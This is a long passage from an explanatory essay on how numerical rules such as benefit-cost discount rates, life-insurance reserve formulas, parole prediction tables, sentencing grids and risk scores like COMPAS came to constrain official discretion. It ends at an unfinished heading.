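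The people affected by the planning rate followed it closely. In October 1973 the Council changed the formula again, and less than five months later Congress put a formula into law. It ties the rate to Treasury yields and lets it move by no more than a quarter of a percentage point a year. Since the mid-2000s the White House has bypassed this formula by choosing which authorised projects to include in its budget request partly on the basis of ratios recalculated at 7%, a rate meant to reflect private returns on capital. As of 2016 it largely left out projects with a ratio below 2.5. Our imaginary dam would have needed benefits of about 4 a year to pass at the planning rate of 3.125%, but about 18 a year to get into the budget request.

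The Congressional Research Service gives the example of a flood wall and levee at Cedar Rapids, Iowa, whose benefit-cost ratio was 1.2 at the 4.125% planning rate and 0.69 at 7%. The ratio for a project to keep rebuilding beaches and dunes in New Jersey fell only from 2.3 to 1.9, because its costs, like its benefits, are spread over 50 years. A high rate therefore favours some kinds of project over others. Recalculating every ratio at 7% also makes it possible to compare projects that the Corps assessed in different decades at different rates. By then, however, the Corps has already used the lower planning rate to choose between options such as a flood wall and buying out the houses behind it.

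Economists have good arguments for both high and low discount rates. A high rate reflects the return that money spent on a dam could have earned elsewhere, while a low rate gives more weight to people who will live near the dam in fifty years. Economists also criticise the Corps for using a planning rate that includes inflation with benefit forecasts that do not, which makes distant benefits look smaller than they should. Uniform rules stopped the Corps from picking its own rate for each dam and moved the choice to the budget office and Congress, which could each pick a rate for hundreds of dams at once.

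### Did the test stop bad projects?

An analyst who cannot change the discount rate can still change the forecast. At 6%, the imaginary dam passes if someone raises its expected benefits from 5 a year to 6.4, perhaps by predicting faster growth in the towns downstream or adding benefits from boating and fishing. Critics have long accused the Corps of inflating its forecasts in ways like these. The National Wildlife Federation (2004) wrote of "credible and mounting evidence" of flaws in the economic justification of its projects. The Cato Institute's *Cutting the Army Corps of Engineers* says that the agency has a history of distorting its analyses. The charge carries some weight because an environmental group and a think tank that favours small government do not often agree, though each had its own reasons for wanting the Corps to build less.

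The Congressional Research Service provides a small independent check by listing 13 projects with the benefit-cost ratio that Congress saw when authorising them and a later ratio calculated at a 7% discount rate. Two of them, flood works at Brays Bayou in Texas and the deepening of the Delaware River channel, were planned using rates above 7%. The lower rate should have raised their ratios, since most of their costs come early. Instead, Brays Bayou fell from 3.0 to 2.2 and the Delaware project from 1.4 to 1.2, so the estimated costs must have risen or the estimated benefits fallen in the meantime. Two projects are far too few to show a general bias, and an honest forecast can also turn out too high.

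It is even harder to count the bad projects that the test stopped. The executive branch does not recommend a project to Congress unless its benefits exceed its costs, so most projects that fail the test leave little public record. Some engineers presumably never propose a dam that they expect to fail. Around 1950, planners estimated that the rest of a flood-control scheme for the Central Valley would cost $270 million, with a benefit-cost ratio of about 0.8, and deferred construction until local growth had raised the benefits. This could count as a success for the test, or the test may only have delayed a bad project until the forecast improved.

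The ratio also omits some benefits and costs. In 1936 Congress asked about benefits to anyone, but later guidelines narrowed the analysis to particular categories, chiefly the national output of goods and services. The Corps has typically left out the value of a restored wetland and the loss of a damaged one, because both are hard to price. This favours designs that produce countable benefits at the expense of the river, as one would expect from Holmstrom and Milgrom's model.

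A published calculation has not always ended the argument, either. Another essay from the Cato Institute follows more than a century of conflict over flood control in Washington state's Chehalis Basin and concludes that cost-benefit analysis failed to calm the dispute and even contributed to the deadlock. The essay presents the basin as typical, though one basin cannot establish that. A more modest claim is that the method makes opponents state which forecast or price they reject. Utilities and railroads could challenge the Corps this way in the 1940s only because it had to show its figures.

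### From dams to air pollution

In 1981 President Ronald Reagan extended the requirement from public works to regulation with an executive order that made agencies analyze the costs and benefits of economically important rules. Great Lakes Now describes the order as one of his efforts to cut regulatory costs. In 1993 President Bill Clinton replaced Reagan's order with one that still governs major regulations. The Office of Management and Budget, successor to the Bureau of the Budget, oversees the analyses and issued detailed guidance for them, Circular A-4, in 2003.

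The Corps accepted stricter rules under attack from rivals that could hurt it, whereas in this case a president imposed the calculation on agencies that already worked for him. His approach is closer to the central control that Scott described than to the self-defence that Porter described. It also reversed the usual effect of the test. Strict analysis tends to stop the government from spending money on dams, but when applied to pollution limits it tends to stop the government from restricting companies.

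The discount rate became as contentious for regulations as it had been for dams. The 2003 circular used rates of 3% and 7%. In November 2023 the Biden administration issued a new circular with a single rate of 2%, at which the imaginary dam's ratio would be 1.57. The Environmental Data & Governance Initiative's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* argues that experts widely support the lower rate and that it does more to protect future generations. In January 2025 President Donald Trump issued Executive Order 14192, which ordered the new circular withdrawn. The budget office withdrew it in February and reinstated the 2003 version, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*.

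The same executive order created a separate set of accounts for what new rules cost and what deregulation saves. *Accounting Methods under EO 14192*, by OIRA, the White House office that reviews regulations, applies a 7% discount rate to these accounts. An ongoing cost of $200 million that a rule first imposes in 2025 is recorded as $187 million. OIRA argues that the rate favours neither costs nor savings, because either may come first. But the accounts cover only costs and cost savings, so they leave out a rule's health benefits.

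In January 2026, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) went further and stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of reducing two air pollutants, ozone and fine particles (PM2.5). The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026) traces the change to the analysis for a rule on combustion turbines, and notes that long-term exposure to these pollutants is linked to asthma, heart and lung disease and early death. An internal email reported in The New York Times's *E.P.A. to Stop Considering Lives Saved by Limiting Air Pollution* (2026) showed that the change would cover every proposal from the agency's air office.

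The EPA's stated reason was that its earlier figures had given the public "a false sense of precision", especially now that emissions have fallen. Axios' *The fallout from EPA's pollution shift* (2026) reported that the agency said it would resume once its models met "rigorous" standards. It would keep estimating the emissions themselves in the meantime. ABC News (2026) reported that Lee Zeldin, the agency's head, insisted it would still consider lives saved when setting limits.

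Critics of cost-benefit analysis have complained about false precision for decades. The complaint is serious, because a single dollar figure can hide wide disagreement about how many deaths a pollutant causes and what preventing one is worth. But the usual remedy for an uncertain estimate is to publish a range. Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* objects that the agency was attacking peer-reviewed methods it had used for decades. Great Lakes Now points out that decision-makers no longer have a clear way to compare a rule's costs with its health benefits.

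Leaving the figure out restores some of the EPA's discretion. The agency may weigh health as carefully as before, but outsiders cannot check how it compared a thousand early deaths with a billion dollars in compliance costs. Economists outside the agency can still estimate the harm. In November 2026, Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* put the harm from added air pollution at about $780 billion if the government repeals its standards for cars and power plants. In the 1940s, railroads and utilities could question the Corps at a hearing, line by line, about its own estimates. Critics of the EPA now have to supply the estimate themselves, and the agency can dismiss it as too uncertain to use.

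## Life insurance: British actuaries and American reserve formulas

A life insurer promises a payment that may not fall due for fifty years, and the buyer will not be alive to complain if the company fails to make it. In the mid-nineteenth century, lawmakers in Britain and Massachusetts worried that companies were making promises they could not keep. Massachusetts passed a law in 1858 that fixed how insurers must calculate what they owe. Parliament investigated the problem in 1853 and legislated in 1870, after some large failures, but it left the calculation to actuaries, the specialists who use death rates and interest rates to price insurance.

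### What a reserve is

People become more likely to die as they age, so a price that matched the risk would rise every year. Most life insurers charge a level premium instead. Frederick Hendriks, an actuary at the Globe Insurance Company in London, explained in his 1854 article *On the First Parliamentary Committee on Insurance* that each payment therefore includes part of the price of later years. The company may have to look after that money for eighty years. Hendriks thought the public hardly understood this.

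Suppose a three-year policy costs an insurer, on average, 10 in claims in the first year, 20 in the second and 30 in the third. Leaving aside interest, running costs and the few customers who die and stop paying, a level premium of 20 a year covers the claims. After one year the insurer has 10 left over for each customer. It needs to keep that 10 rather than count it as profit, because over the next two years it expects to pay 50 in claims and collect only 40 in premiums. The reserve is this difference between expected future claims and expected future premiums.

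Over longer periods interest matters a great deal. To pay a debt of 1,000 in 20 years, an insurer whose investments earn a yearly rate *r* needs

1,000/(1 + *r*)²⁰

today. That is about 554 at 3% and 456 at 4%. An insurer holding 500 is therefore 54 short on the first assumption and has 44 to spare on the second. It breaks even at about 3.5%, and nobody in 1853 knew what money would earn until 1873.

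How a company treats running costs can matter even more. Say the company in the three-year example really charges 26 a year, of which 6 goes on agents and offices. If it counts the full 26 as future income, after one year it expects to collect 52 over the remaining two years and pay claims of 50, so it seems to need no reserve. But it will spend 12 of that 52 on running the business. A net valuation avoids this mistake by counting only the other 20 a year.

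### What the actuaries told Parliament

An Act of 1844 had made it easy to register an insurance company in Britain with very little money. By Hendriks's count, about 200 life offices were active ten years later, with some £150 million insured, and another 140 had registered provisionally. He estimated that the shareholders of offices founded before the Act had paid in more than £100,000 per company on average, and those of newer offices less than £10,000. At several of the new offices, deducting a proper reserve left none of this capital.

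James Wilson, the free trader who founded *The Economist*, asked the House of Commons for an inquiry in 1853. He conceded that there was some justice in the argument that government supervision might weaken competition and create "a false reliance upon the Government" (Hansard, *Assurance Associations*).

The committee wanted to know how the state could tell a sound company from an unsound one. According to Surfing Complexity's *Book review* (2024), which draws on Porter's *Trust in Numbers*, experienced actuaries from reputable offices replied that no set procedure could do it. They said that their methods were not precise and that a company's soundness depended on judgement and discretion. If the state imposed uniform rules of calculation, they said, the result might only be "uniform errors". When the committee asked about the accuracy of companies' financial reports, the witness Samuel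 Ingall answered that the best security was character.

Charles Ansell had given an earlier committee a similar warning about who would apply such rules. He feared that the post of government actuary would go to "some gentlemen of high mathematical talents, recently removed from one of our Universities", who had no experience of the business.

The argument against a uniform table and interest rate had merit. Actuaries' tables, which parole boards later imitated for prisoners, describe groups. One office might insure only people its doctors had examined and lend only on good mortgages, while another took anyone and speculated, yet a uniform table and rate would make the two look equally safe. But a dishonest manager could also have said that his company's strength lay in his judgement, and members of Parliament had little except reputation by which to check such a claim. This favoured the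 witnesses from established offices over the promoters of new ones.

The committee largely sided with the profession. It proposed a separate law for insurers and a requirement that each new company have at least £10,000 of paid-up capital, invested in government securities. The journal of the Institute of Actuaries, the professional body in London, reprinted *The report from the Select Committee on Assurance Associations* with evident satisfaction, noting that the recommendations matched the Institute's resolutions of that April almost exactly.

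Hendriks thought this far too weak. A company that had insured £10 million would need the same £10,000 as one that had insured £100,000, so he suggested a sliding scale. The government bonds could also lose value. If a company bought them at a price of 92 and had to sell at 55, as could happen in wartime, its £10,000 would shrink to about £6,000. So at least one leading actuary wanted a stricter numerical rule than Parliament had in mind. His rule would have restricted the promoters of new companies, who competed with the Globe, and left actuaries free to value policies as they thought right.

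### Failures and the Act of 1870

Parliament passed the separate law only after some large companies had failed. The Albert Life Assurance Company collapsed in 1869, and the European Assurance Society was soon in serious trouble. Both had grown by taking over other insurers, so people who had carefully chosen a small, prudent company could find their policies depended on a reckless one. Stephen Cave moved the second reading of the Life Assurance Companies Bill in February 1870.

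The resulting Act made new companies deposit £20,000, which they got back once they had built up a large enough fund. Every company had to publish yearly accounts in a standard form. At longer intervals, an actuary had to investigate its finances, and the company had to file a summary of the results with the government's Board of Trade. The summary had to state the mortality table, interest rate and principles used in the valuation, but the Act did not prescribe any of them.

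Under these rules, an insurer holding 500 against the debt of 1,000 could call itself solvent by assuming 4% interest, but it had to publish that rate. A reader who thought 3% more prudent could then object. Few policyholders would have known enough to do this, but rival actuaries, brokers and financial journalists did. By 1874 all 125 British companies had sent in accounts, and most had filed the actuary's summary. The Spectator welcomed the Board of Trade's report on them as the first that let "an ordinary man" choose an insurer intelligently, though this was probably too optimistic.

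The 1870 Act doesn't fit a simple theory that distrust produces formulas. Thousands of families had just lost money or feared losing it, yet Parliament still let actuaries choose their own assumptions. Porter would say that the profession was strong enough to deflect the attack, and its influence on the 1853 report supports him. The actuaries also benefited because people mostly blamed company promoters and many politicians opposed state supervision on principle. Whichever of these reasons mattered most, the actuaries gave up privacy but kept their discretion, while the US Army Corps of Engineers lost much of both seventy years later.

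The British approach relied on a conscientious actuary and could go badly wrong without one. Equitable Life, founded in 1762, closed to new customers in December 2000 because it could not afford its pension guarantees. For much of the 1990s, one man had been both its chief executive and its appointed actuary, the person the regulator relied on for an independent view of the company's financial health.

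### Elizur Wright and the Massachusetts formula

Something close to what Ansell feared happened in Boston. Elizur Wright had taught mathematics at a college in Ohio before he became an antislavery campaigner and newspaper editor, according to Infoplease's *Wright, Elizur*. He had never worked inside a life insurance company. On a visit to London in the 1840s, he saw old men who could no longer pay their premiums auction their policies to speculators. In 1852 a broker handed him a company's advertising booklet, and he quickly saw that no company could keep the promises in it and stay solvent, according to BusinessMirror's *Elizur Wright* (2022).

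Wright said so in public. The insurers first suspected blackmail, then discovered that he knew more about the subject than they did. According to Agency Checklists, he refused to retract his statements unless the companies corrected their advertising and put their finances in better order, and several company presidents invited him in to talk. His valuation tables came out in 1853. Before then, according to the Library of Congress (2012), insurers basically guessed a policy's value from how healthy the customer looked. The Library also repeats a rumour that Wright made more than 250,000 calculations for the tables, and reports that six copies sold for $365 each, then a very large sum.

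The law Wright lobbied for, passed in 1858, required life insurers doing business in Massachusetts to hold assets at least equal to their net reserves, calculated with a prescribed mortality table and 4% interest. State commissioners, including Wright, calculated the reserves themselves from the companies' lists of policies. The table was based on the pooled records of seventeen British offices, supplied by actuaries who opposed uniform rules.

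A company that fell short of the required reserve could lose its right to sell in the state, whatever its managers' reputation. One of the first to lose it was the International Life Assurance Society, a London company that Massachusetts expelled about a decade before 1870, when English courts were winding it up. One company is weak evidence for the formula, but in this case an outsider using a table detected a problem that the managers' character had not prevented.

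People distrusted insurers in both Britain and Massachusetts, but only Massachusetts adopted a reserve formula. American companies had an additional reason to accept strict rules. According to Gift Planning History's *Elizur Wright, champion of financial consumers’ rights* (2019), responsible insurers feared that customers would give up on life insurance because they could not tell sound companies from unsound ones. A state test that weaker rivals might fail was therefore useful to a sound company, much as an audit is.

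The United States also lacked an actuarial profession that could offer its judgment in place of a formula. *Sketches of Early North American Actuaries* includes one actuary's explanation that he and his colleagues had not formed a society because too many men called themselves actuaries without deserving the title, and a society could hardly have kept them out. He named Wright, with respect, among those who were not properly actuaries. American actuaries had no national body until 1889, whereas the London Institute, founded in 1848, could pass resolutions and have a parliamentary committee adopt them. This fits Porter's account well, since Americans adopted the formula when nobody could vouch for their experts.

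Distance may explain the American reserve formulas as much as distrust does. A Massachusetts commissioner had to judge companies based in New York, Connecticut and London, and could not know their managers personally, even if all of them were honest.

### What the formula caught and what it missed

Once the state had calculated a reserve for every policy, it could use the number to protect customers whose policies lapsed, as well as to check solvency. Companies had commonly cancelled a policy after one missed premium and kept everything the customer had paid in. A Massachusetts law of 1861 stopped them from keeping the whole reserve, and an 1880 law required them to pay out the value of a lapsed policy in cash. Such a right would have been hard to enforce while only the company's own actuary could say what a policy was worth.

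States that believed in reserve formulas chose different ones. New York adopted a legal standard in 1866 with 5% interest, then changed to another mortality table and 4.5% in 1868. At 4.5%, an insurer needed to hold about 415 today for a debt of 1,000 due in 20 years, compared with 456 under the Massachusetts standard. An insurer holding 430 was therefore solvent in New York but insolvent in Massachusetts. By about 1870, six other states had followed New York's standard and four had followed that of Massachusetts. The rule moved the choice of interest rate from the company to a legislature, as later happened with the discount rate for dams.

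The formula also covered only what a company owed, so it could not show whether the company's investments were worth what it claimed. Many American life insurers failed or closed in the depression of the 1870s, when land and mortgages lost value. A company might hold 600 in mortgages against a reserve of 456 and still be ruined if the land behind them would sell for only 300.

Sound young companies could fail the test too. If the agent takes a first-year commission of 13 on the earlier three-year policy with a premium of 26, the company has 3 left after paying 10 in claims, but a net valuation requires a reserve of 10. The policy is worth selling, since it brings in 78 over three years and costs 73, but each new customer at first makes the company look 7 poorer. The test therefore favoured old companies with few new customers relative to their size. American regulators later approved reserve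 methods that allow for high first-year costs.

The actuaries who warned of uniform errors had a point. Most states kept using New York's 1868 mortality table into the 1940s, although people were living much longer by then. For life insurance, the error mostly made policies more expensive than necessary, and many companies could return the excess to customers as dividends. For annuities, which pay people for as long as they live, the same error would have been dangerous, because every company would have underestimated its debts at the same time.

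### Shadow insurance

The formulas grew more elaborate in the twentieth century, as did insurers' methods of avoiding them. In the early 2000s American regulators sharply raised the reserves required for some long-term policies with guaranteed premiums. Insurers argued that the new figures were far higher than any realistic estimate of claims, and many then found a way to hold smaller reserves.

Suppose the rules make an insurer hold 554 against a debt of 1,000, but the insurer thinks 456 is enough. It can set up a sister company somewhere with looser rules and pay it to take over the debt, an arrangement called reinsurance. The sister company holds 456, or counts a bank's promise to lend as part of its assets. The first insurer no longer has to hold the reserve, and the group has freed 98. The customer's contract is still with the first insurer, which must pay if the sister company cannot.

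*Shadow Insurance* (Koijen and Yogo, 2016) found that the liabilities American life insurers had passed to such affiliates grew from $11 billion in 2002 to $364 billion in 2012. The insurers that did this had about half the market, and they passed on 25 cents of every dollar insured in 2012, up from 2 cents in 2002. The affiliates were less regulated than the companies selling the policies and had no credit ratings. Retirement Income Journal's *Shedding Light on Shadow Reinsurance* lists Bermuda, the Cayman Islands, South Carolina and Vermont among the places where they were based.

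When Koijen and Yogo adjusted the insurers' accounts as if the liabilities had never been moved to affiliates, a standard measure of capital relative to risk fell by 53 percentage points, equivalent to three steps down in credit rating. The estimated probability of default rose 3.5-fold. The resulting risk could still be small, since a 0.2% annual chance of default, for example, would become 0.7%. The adjustment also rests on assumptions about the affiliates, which disclose much less than ordinary insurers do.

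Some of this was surely gaming. The reserve rule applied to each company separately, but the danger to customers depended on the whole group, and insurers took advantage of the difference. But if the required reserves really were excessive, moving the debt partly corrected a bad formula. Koijen and Yogo accept that looser capital requirements could lower the cost of issuing policies and make the retail market more efficient. Outsiders could not tell how much of the $364 billion reflected prudent estimates and how much reflected thin reserves, because insurers had moved the debts to places where fewer people could inspect them. The 1870 Act had at least required British companies to publish their assumptions.

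### Models and judgement return

American regulators responded by requiring affiliates, from 2015, to back a specified part of any new business of the most affected kinds with solid assets. They also changed the reserve calculation. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, through which state regulators write model rules, had been working on a system called principle-based reserving. Companies could start using it in 2017, and since 2020 it has been compulsory for most new life insurance policies.

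Under this system, a company with complicated policies calculates its reserve in up to three ways. The first is still a formula with prescribed assumptions. The second projects the company's income and claims through one cautious scenario. The third projects them through many possible paths of interest rates and share prices, then averages the worst 30% of the results. The company generally has to hold the largest reserve calculated.

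An insurer might need reserves of 380, 400, 420, 440, 450, 470, 490, 520, 560 and 600 in ten different scenarios. The worst three average 560. If the formula gives 456 and the single scenario gives 480, the company holds 560, the largest of the three figures. If a more favourable set of scenarios and a milder single projection both gave 430, the company would hold the formula's 456. A company's model can therefore raise the reserve above the formula's figure but not lower it below that figure. The formula is less demanding than the rules it replaced, which is why many insurers wanted the change.

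Actuaries regained some discretion this way, but not the kind of trust Ingall had asked for. A company can use its own record of deaths where it has enough data, and it must estimate how customers will behave. But regulators prescribe safety margins and many of the economic assumptions, and the company must explain its choices in a long report that regulators can challenge. Companies can still use the formula alone for simple policies that pass certain tests.

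As of 2026, the change is still under way. Regulators extended principle-based reserving to most fixed annuities issued from January 2026, though companies may wait until 2029 to adopt it. Policies sold before the new system generally stay under the old formulas until they end, which could be another sixty years for a young customer. Meanwhile, reinsurance abroad has grown into a large business, especially for annuities. Starting with their year-end 2025 accounts, American insurers that have moved large blocks of business this way must have an actuary test whether the assets behind it are adequate. They must show regulators the results, but under the guideline the actuary decides whether the company needs a bigger reserve.

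## Parole boards, sentencing grids and risk scores

Parole lets prisoners serve the last part of a sentence at home under supervision. In the early twentieth century, many American states let a parole board decide how long an offender stayed in prison, and boards often relied on little more than a brief interview. The public mostly saw the boards' mistakes, because newspapers reported on a parolee who robbed a shop but not on one who went back to work.

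### Burgess's tables

The sociologist Ernest Burgess offered parole boards something like an insurer's mortality table. For a report published in 1928, he studied the records of 3,000 men paroled from three Illinois prisons. Schuessler (1955), in *Parole Prediction*, describes how Burgess sorted the men by 21 facts, such as the type of offence, the number of associates and nationality. He gave a man one point for each fact on which men like him had violated parole less often than average. If 28% of all parolees violated but only 20% of those with steady jobs did, a man with a steady job got a point. Burgess then counted how many men with each total had violated. His table for 1,000 men from the prison at Joliet looked like this:

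| Points | Men | Violated parole |
|---|---|---|
| 16–21 | 68 | 1.5% |
| 14–15 | 140 | 2.2% |
| 13 | 91 | 8.8% |
| 12 | 106 | 15.1% |
| 11 | 110 | 22.7% |
| 10 | 88 | 34.1% |
| 7–9 | 287 | 43.9% |
| 5–6 | 85 | 67.1% |
| 2–4 | 25 | 76.0% |

The violation rates rise steadily as the points fall, but using the table reduces prediction errors by only about 15%. Of the 1,000 men, 285 violated, so someone who predicted that every man would succeed would be wrong 285 times. Someone using the table would predict failure only for the 110 men with six points or fewer, because most men failed only in those groups. That forecast would be wrong about 34 of the 110 and would miss 209 violators with more points, making 243 errors. Lloyd Ohlin and Otis Dudley Duncan made the same kind of comparison for 22 published tables in 1949 and found an average improvement of 16%.

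Illinois began using such tables in 1933. *Protecting the Public by Parole and by Parole Prediction* (Burgess, 1936) told prison officials that the average citizen was hostile to parole, and listed Chicago editorials with titles such as "Sloppy Parole". The only answer Burgess knew to a dramatic crime by a parolee was "the appeal to statistics". He and his colleagues had also urged the board to publish audited figures on parole every year. This is close to Porter's account of experts under attack, but the tables left the board most of its discretion. Members received each man's violation rate and weighed it against a psychiatrist's report, his job prospects, an interview and local feeling.

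Burgess reported that men paroled from one prison had violated 24.4% less often than the table predicted, and credited much of this to careful selection and better supervision. Later researchers found similar gaps and blamed the tables. Michael Hakeem compared 1,108 men paroled in 1939 and 1940 with a 1938 table and found that violation rates had dropped in every part of it. Ohlin found the same problem among 8,013 men and worked out a way to update the table every year. When fewer men violate than expected, the board may have improved or the table may be out of date, and the board has a reason to prefer the first explanation.

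By 1955 Illinois was still the only state that regularly used such tables in choosing whom to parole. Boards elsewhere had critics too, so distrust alone did not produce a formula. Illinois also had a group of Chicago sociologists willing to work on the problem for decades, some of them as actuaries inside the prisons. *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice* traces statistical prediction to a darker source, the belief that some classes of people were inherently defective and that the state should lock them up before they could offend. Both explanations may be partly right. Public hostility could explain why officials wanted a table, while nationality may have been included in it because of theories of inborn criminality.

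### The federal parole grid

Around 1970 the US Board of Parole, which decided when federal prisoners could go free, had eight members and held about 12,000 hearings a year. Johnson (1973), in *Federal Parole Procedures*, found that a hearing usually lasted ten or fifteen minutes. Prisoners had no lawyer at the hearing and could not see the file that the decision mostly depended on, and the board did not give reasons. The board informally estimated that the first two members to read a file disagreed about 30% of the time.

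The law professor Kenneth Culp Davis complained in 1969 that the board had never announced any standards for its decisions. Remington, reviewing Davis's book, wrote of "increasing mistrust of government", particularly among the young, the poor and Black Americans. The board was in a weak position to resist such criticism because its members had little job security, and some told Johnson that they had to settle again with every new Attorney General how independent they were. Prisoners were also suing, and some courts had begun to demand written reasons.

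The board worked with outside researchers on a remedy. Members rated cases for the severity of the offence, the risk of failure on parole, and the prisoner's discipline and participation in programmes, and the researchers calculated how much each rating had influenced the decisions. Gottfredson, Wilkins and colleagues, in *The Utilization of Experience in Parole Decision-Making*, describe this as making an implicit policy explicit. The resulting grid therefore reflected the board's existing practice, and nobody had calculated which release dates would best prevent crime.

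The grid had six rows for the severity of the offence and four columns for the prisoner's prospects on parole. The column depended on the "salient factor score", which gave up to 11 points for nine facts about the prisoner. A higher score meant better prospects. *Federal Parole Guidelines* (Hoffman, 1975) gives examples. A car thief with 9 to 11 points could expect to serve 12 to 16 months, while an extortionist with 3 or fewer could expect 55 to 65. A prisoner who had forged $10,000 and had 6 points had a range of 16 to 20 months. He had served 12, so the board told him to come back in six months. All these ranges assumed good conduct in prison.

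Researchers chose the nine facts from more than sixty by studying 902 prisoners released in 1970, and then tested the score on 1,581 others. They counted a release as a success if, for two years, the person received no new sentence of 60 days or more and did not return to prison for violating parole. In the first group, 93% of people with the best scores succeeded, against 50% of those with the worst. In the test group, the figures were 91% and 55%. The difference shrank from 43 percentage points to 36, as often happens when researchers try a score on new people, but stayed large. The board planned to hold people with the worst scores longest, although more than half of those in the test group succeeded.

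Examiners could override the score or go outside the range if they explained why in writing. In the first half of 1975, the board went outside the range in 16.2% of 5,993 initial decisions, with 8.7% below it and 7.5% above. One car thief whose range was 26 to 32 months had to stay in prison longer because he had belonged to a large criminal conspiracy and had recently broken prison rules. The most serious offences had no range. The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) still described the ranges as "merely guidelines".

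The score could also influence people who did not find it very useful. Gottfredson and colleagues gave conference participants the same case summaries with different risk scores or none. Participants considered the score only marginally useful, but the average time they would have held a prisoner still seemed to change with it.

The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *A Comparison of the Federal Sentencing Guidelines Criminal History Category* describes the score as part of an effort to "structure discretion and equalize decision making". The grid also helped the board defend itself in court, where one judge wrote that a prisoner "could hardly ask for a more objective and informative evaluation". But a grid does little for consistency if two examiners would put the same prisoner in different cells. *Better Management and Legislative Changes Are Needed*, a review by Congress's audit office, the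 GAO, found that unclear guidelines had contributed to numerous inaccurate decisions and that examiners had no training programme in how to use them.

### The sentencing guidelines of 1987

A parole grid could make prison terms more even only after judges had imposed them. Marvin Frankel, a federal judge in New York, argued in *Criminal Sentences: Law Without Order* (1973) that judges had almost unchecked power over sentences. Many liberals in Congress thought this power hurt poor and Black defendants, while many conservatives thought it made judges too lenient. In 1984 they joined to pass a law that created the U.S. Sentencing Commission to write guidelines for federal courts, according to the Office of Justice Programs. The same law abolished parole for future federal offenders, so the judge's sentence would largely determine how long they served.

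The guidelines took effect in November 1987. They use a table with 43 offence levels and six categories of criminal record. The judge adds or subtracts levels for facts about the crime, then reads off a range of months. Under the modern rules, for example, a bank robber with no record who shows a gun starts at level 20 for robbery. The bank adds 2 levels, the gun adds 5, and an early guilty plea usually takes off 3, which gives level 24 and a range of 51 to 63 months.

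But the prosecutor chooses the charges. Showing a gun during a robbery is also a separate federal crime, with a minimum of seven years on top of any other sentence. If the prosecutor adds that charge, the five levels for the gun no longer apply. The robbery falls to level 19, or 30 to 37 months, but the extra 84 months bring the total to between 114 and 121 months, about twice the sentence for the same robbery without the added charge.

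Many federal courts assign cases to judges at random, so lasting differences between judges' average sentences must come mainly from the judges. Using this fact, James Anderson, Jeffrey Kling and Kate Stith found in a 1999 study that the expected gap between two typical judges was about 17% of the average sentence, or 4.9 months, just before the guidelines. In the first years after, it fell to about 11%, or 3.9 months, so much of the disparity remained.

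In *United States v. Booker* (2005), the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory. It held that mandatory guidelines violated the right to a jury trial, because judges were raising sentences based on facts that no jury had found. It did not decide that judges deserved more trust. Differences between judges then grew. Crystal Yang estimated in 2014 that being assigned a judge one standard deviation harsher than average added 2.8 months to a sentence before *Booker*, and 5.9 months after *Booker* and later rulings that loosened the guidelines further.

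Those studies could not show what happened before a case reached the judge. Marit Rehavi and Sonja Starr followed federal cases from arrest to sentence and reported in 2014 that Black men received sentences about 10% longer than those of white men with similar arrest offenses and criminal records. Prosecutors' initial charges, especially those with mandatory minimums, could explain at least half of that gap. A study that compared only people convicted of the same charge would have missed that part of the gap.

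Rehavi and Starr's results are good evidence that prosecutors have wide discretion, but weaker evidence that it came from the guidelines. Congress passed harsh mandatory minimums for drug crimes in 1986, which would have given prosecutors more power under any sentencing table. The guidelines probably added to that power, because a judge bound to a narrow range could do less to offset a severe charge.

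### What a risk score measures

Modern risk scores work much as Burgess's did, usually with more data and better statistics. One of the best known is COMPAS, which rates defendants from 1 to 10. Prisoners with a salient factor score received an item-by-item breakdown, but Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, has treated its formula as a trade secret. Defendants therefore cannot check how their scores were calculated, even if the formula is consistent.

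Risk scores are meant to predict crime, but nobody has a record of every crime, so researchers usually count new arrests or convictions. These depend on where the police look. Suppose that 40 of every 100 people released in each of two neighbourhoods commit another drug offence, and the police catch half of them in one neighbourhood and a quarter in the other. The records would show rates of 20% and 10%, and a score fitted to them would rate people from the first neighbourhood as twice as risky. The score would also appear accurate when tested on the same kind of records. Rearrest is a better proxy for crimes such as murder, which the police usually hear about wherever they happen.

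In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica accused COMPAS of bias against Black defendants in Broward County, Florida. It found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely to have been labelled high-risk as white defendants who did not reoffend. Northpointe replied that the label meant the same thing for both groups, because about the same share of labelled people in each group went on to reoffend. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) reanalysed the data, using 6,150 Black and white defendants, and showed that the two findings are compatible. She also showed that if the groups reoffend at different rates, a score with the property Northpointe defended must have different error rates for the two groups.

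Let *p* be the share of a group who reoffend, *v* the share of flagged people who reoffend, and *m* the share of reoffenders whom the score misses. The false alarm rate, meaning the share of people flagged among those who do not reoffend, is then

[*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − *v*)/*v*] × (1 − *m*).

Suppose that 60% of flagged people reoffend and the score misses 40% of reoffenders. In a group of 1,000 where half reoffend, it flags 300 of the 500 reoffenders. Those 300 are 60% of everyone flagged, so it also wrongly flags 200 of the 500 people who do not reoffend, or 40%. In another group of 1,000 where only 30% reoffend, it flags 180 of the 300 reoffenders and wrongly flags 120 of the other 700 people, or about 17%.

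The designers could lower the first group's false alarm rate to 17% by flagging far fewer people in it. If 60% of those flagged still reoffended, the score would then miss about 74% of the group's reoffenders instead of 40%. Alternatively, they could let the same label mean a different chance of reoffending in each group. Someone has to choose which inequality to accept unless the groups reoffend at the same rate or the score predicts perfectly.

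In the Broward data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If *v* and *m* were the same for both groups, the formula would give Black defendants a false alarm rate about 1.6 times that of white defendants. The actual gap was wider, mainly because COMPAS missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders. If the police were quicker to arrest Black residents for the same conduct, some of the 12-point difference comes from using arrests as a proxy for reoffending.

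Choosing the cutoff for "high risk" involves another value judgement. Chouldechova cites estimates that missing a reoffender costs from 2.6 to more than 15 times as much as a false alarm. If the ratio is *c*, flagging anyone whose chance of reoffending is above 1/(1 + *c*) minimises expected cost. That cutoff is about 28% at a ratio of 2.6 and about 6% at a ratio of 15. A court could jail many more people by using the lower cutoff, without changing the formula that predicts their behaviour.

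### When judges can ignore the score

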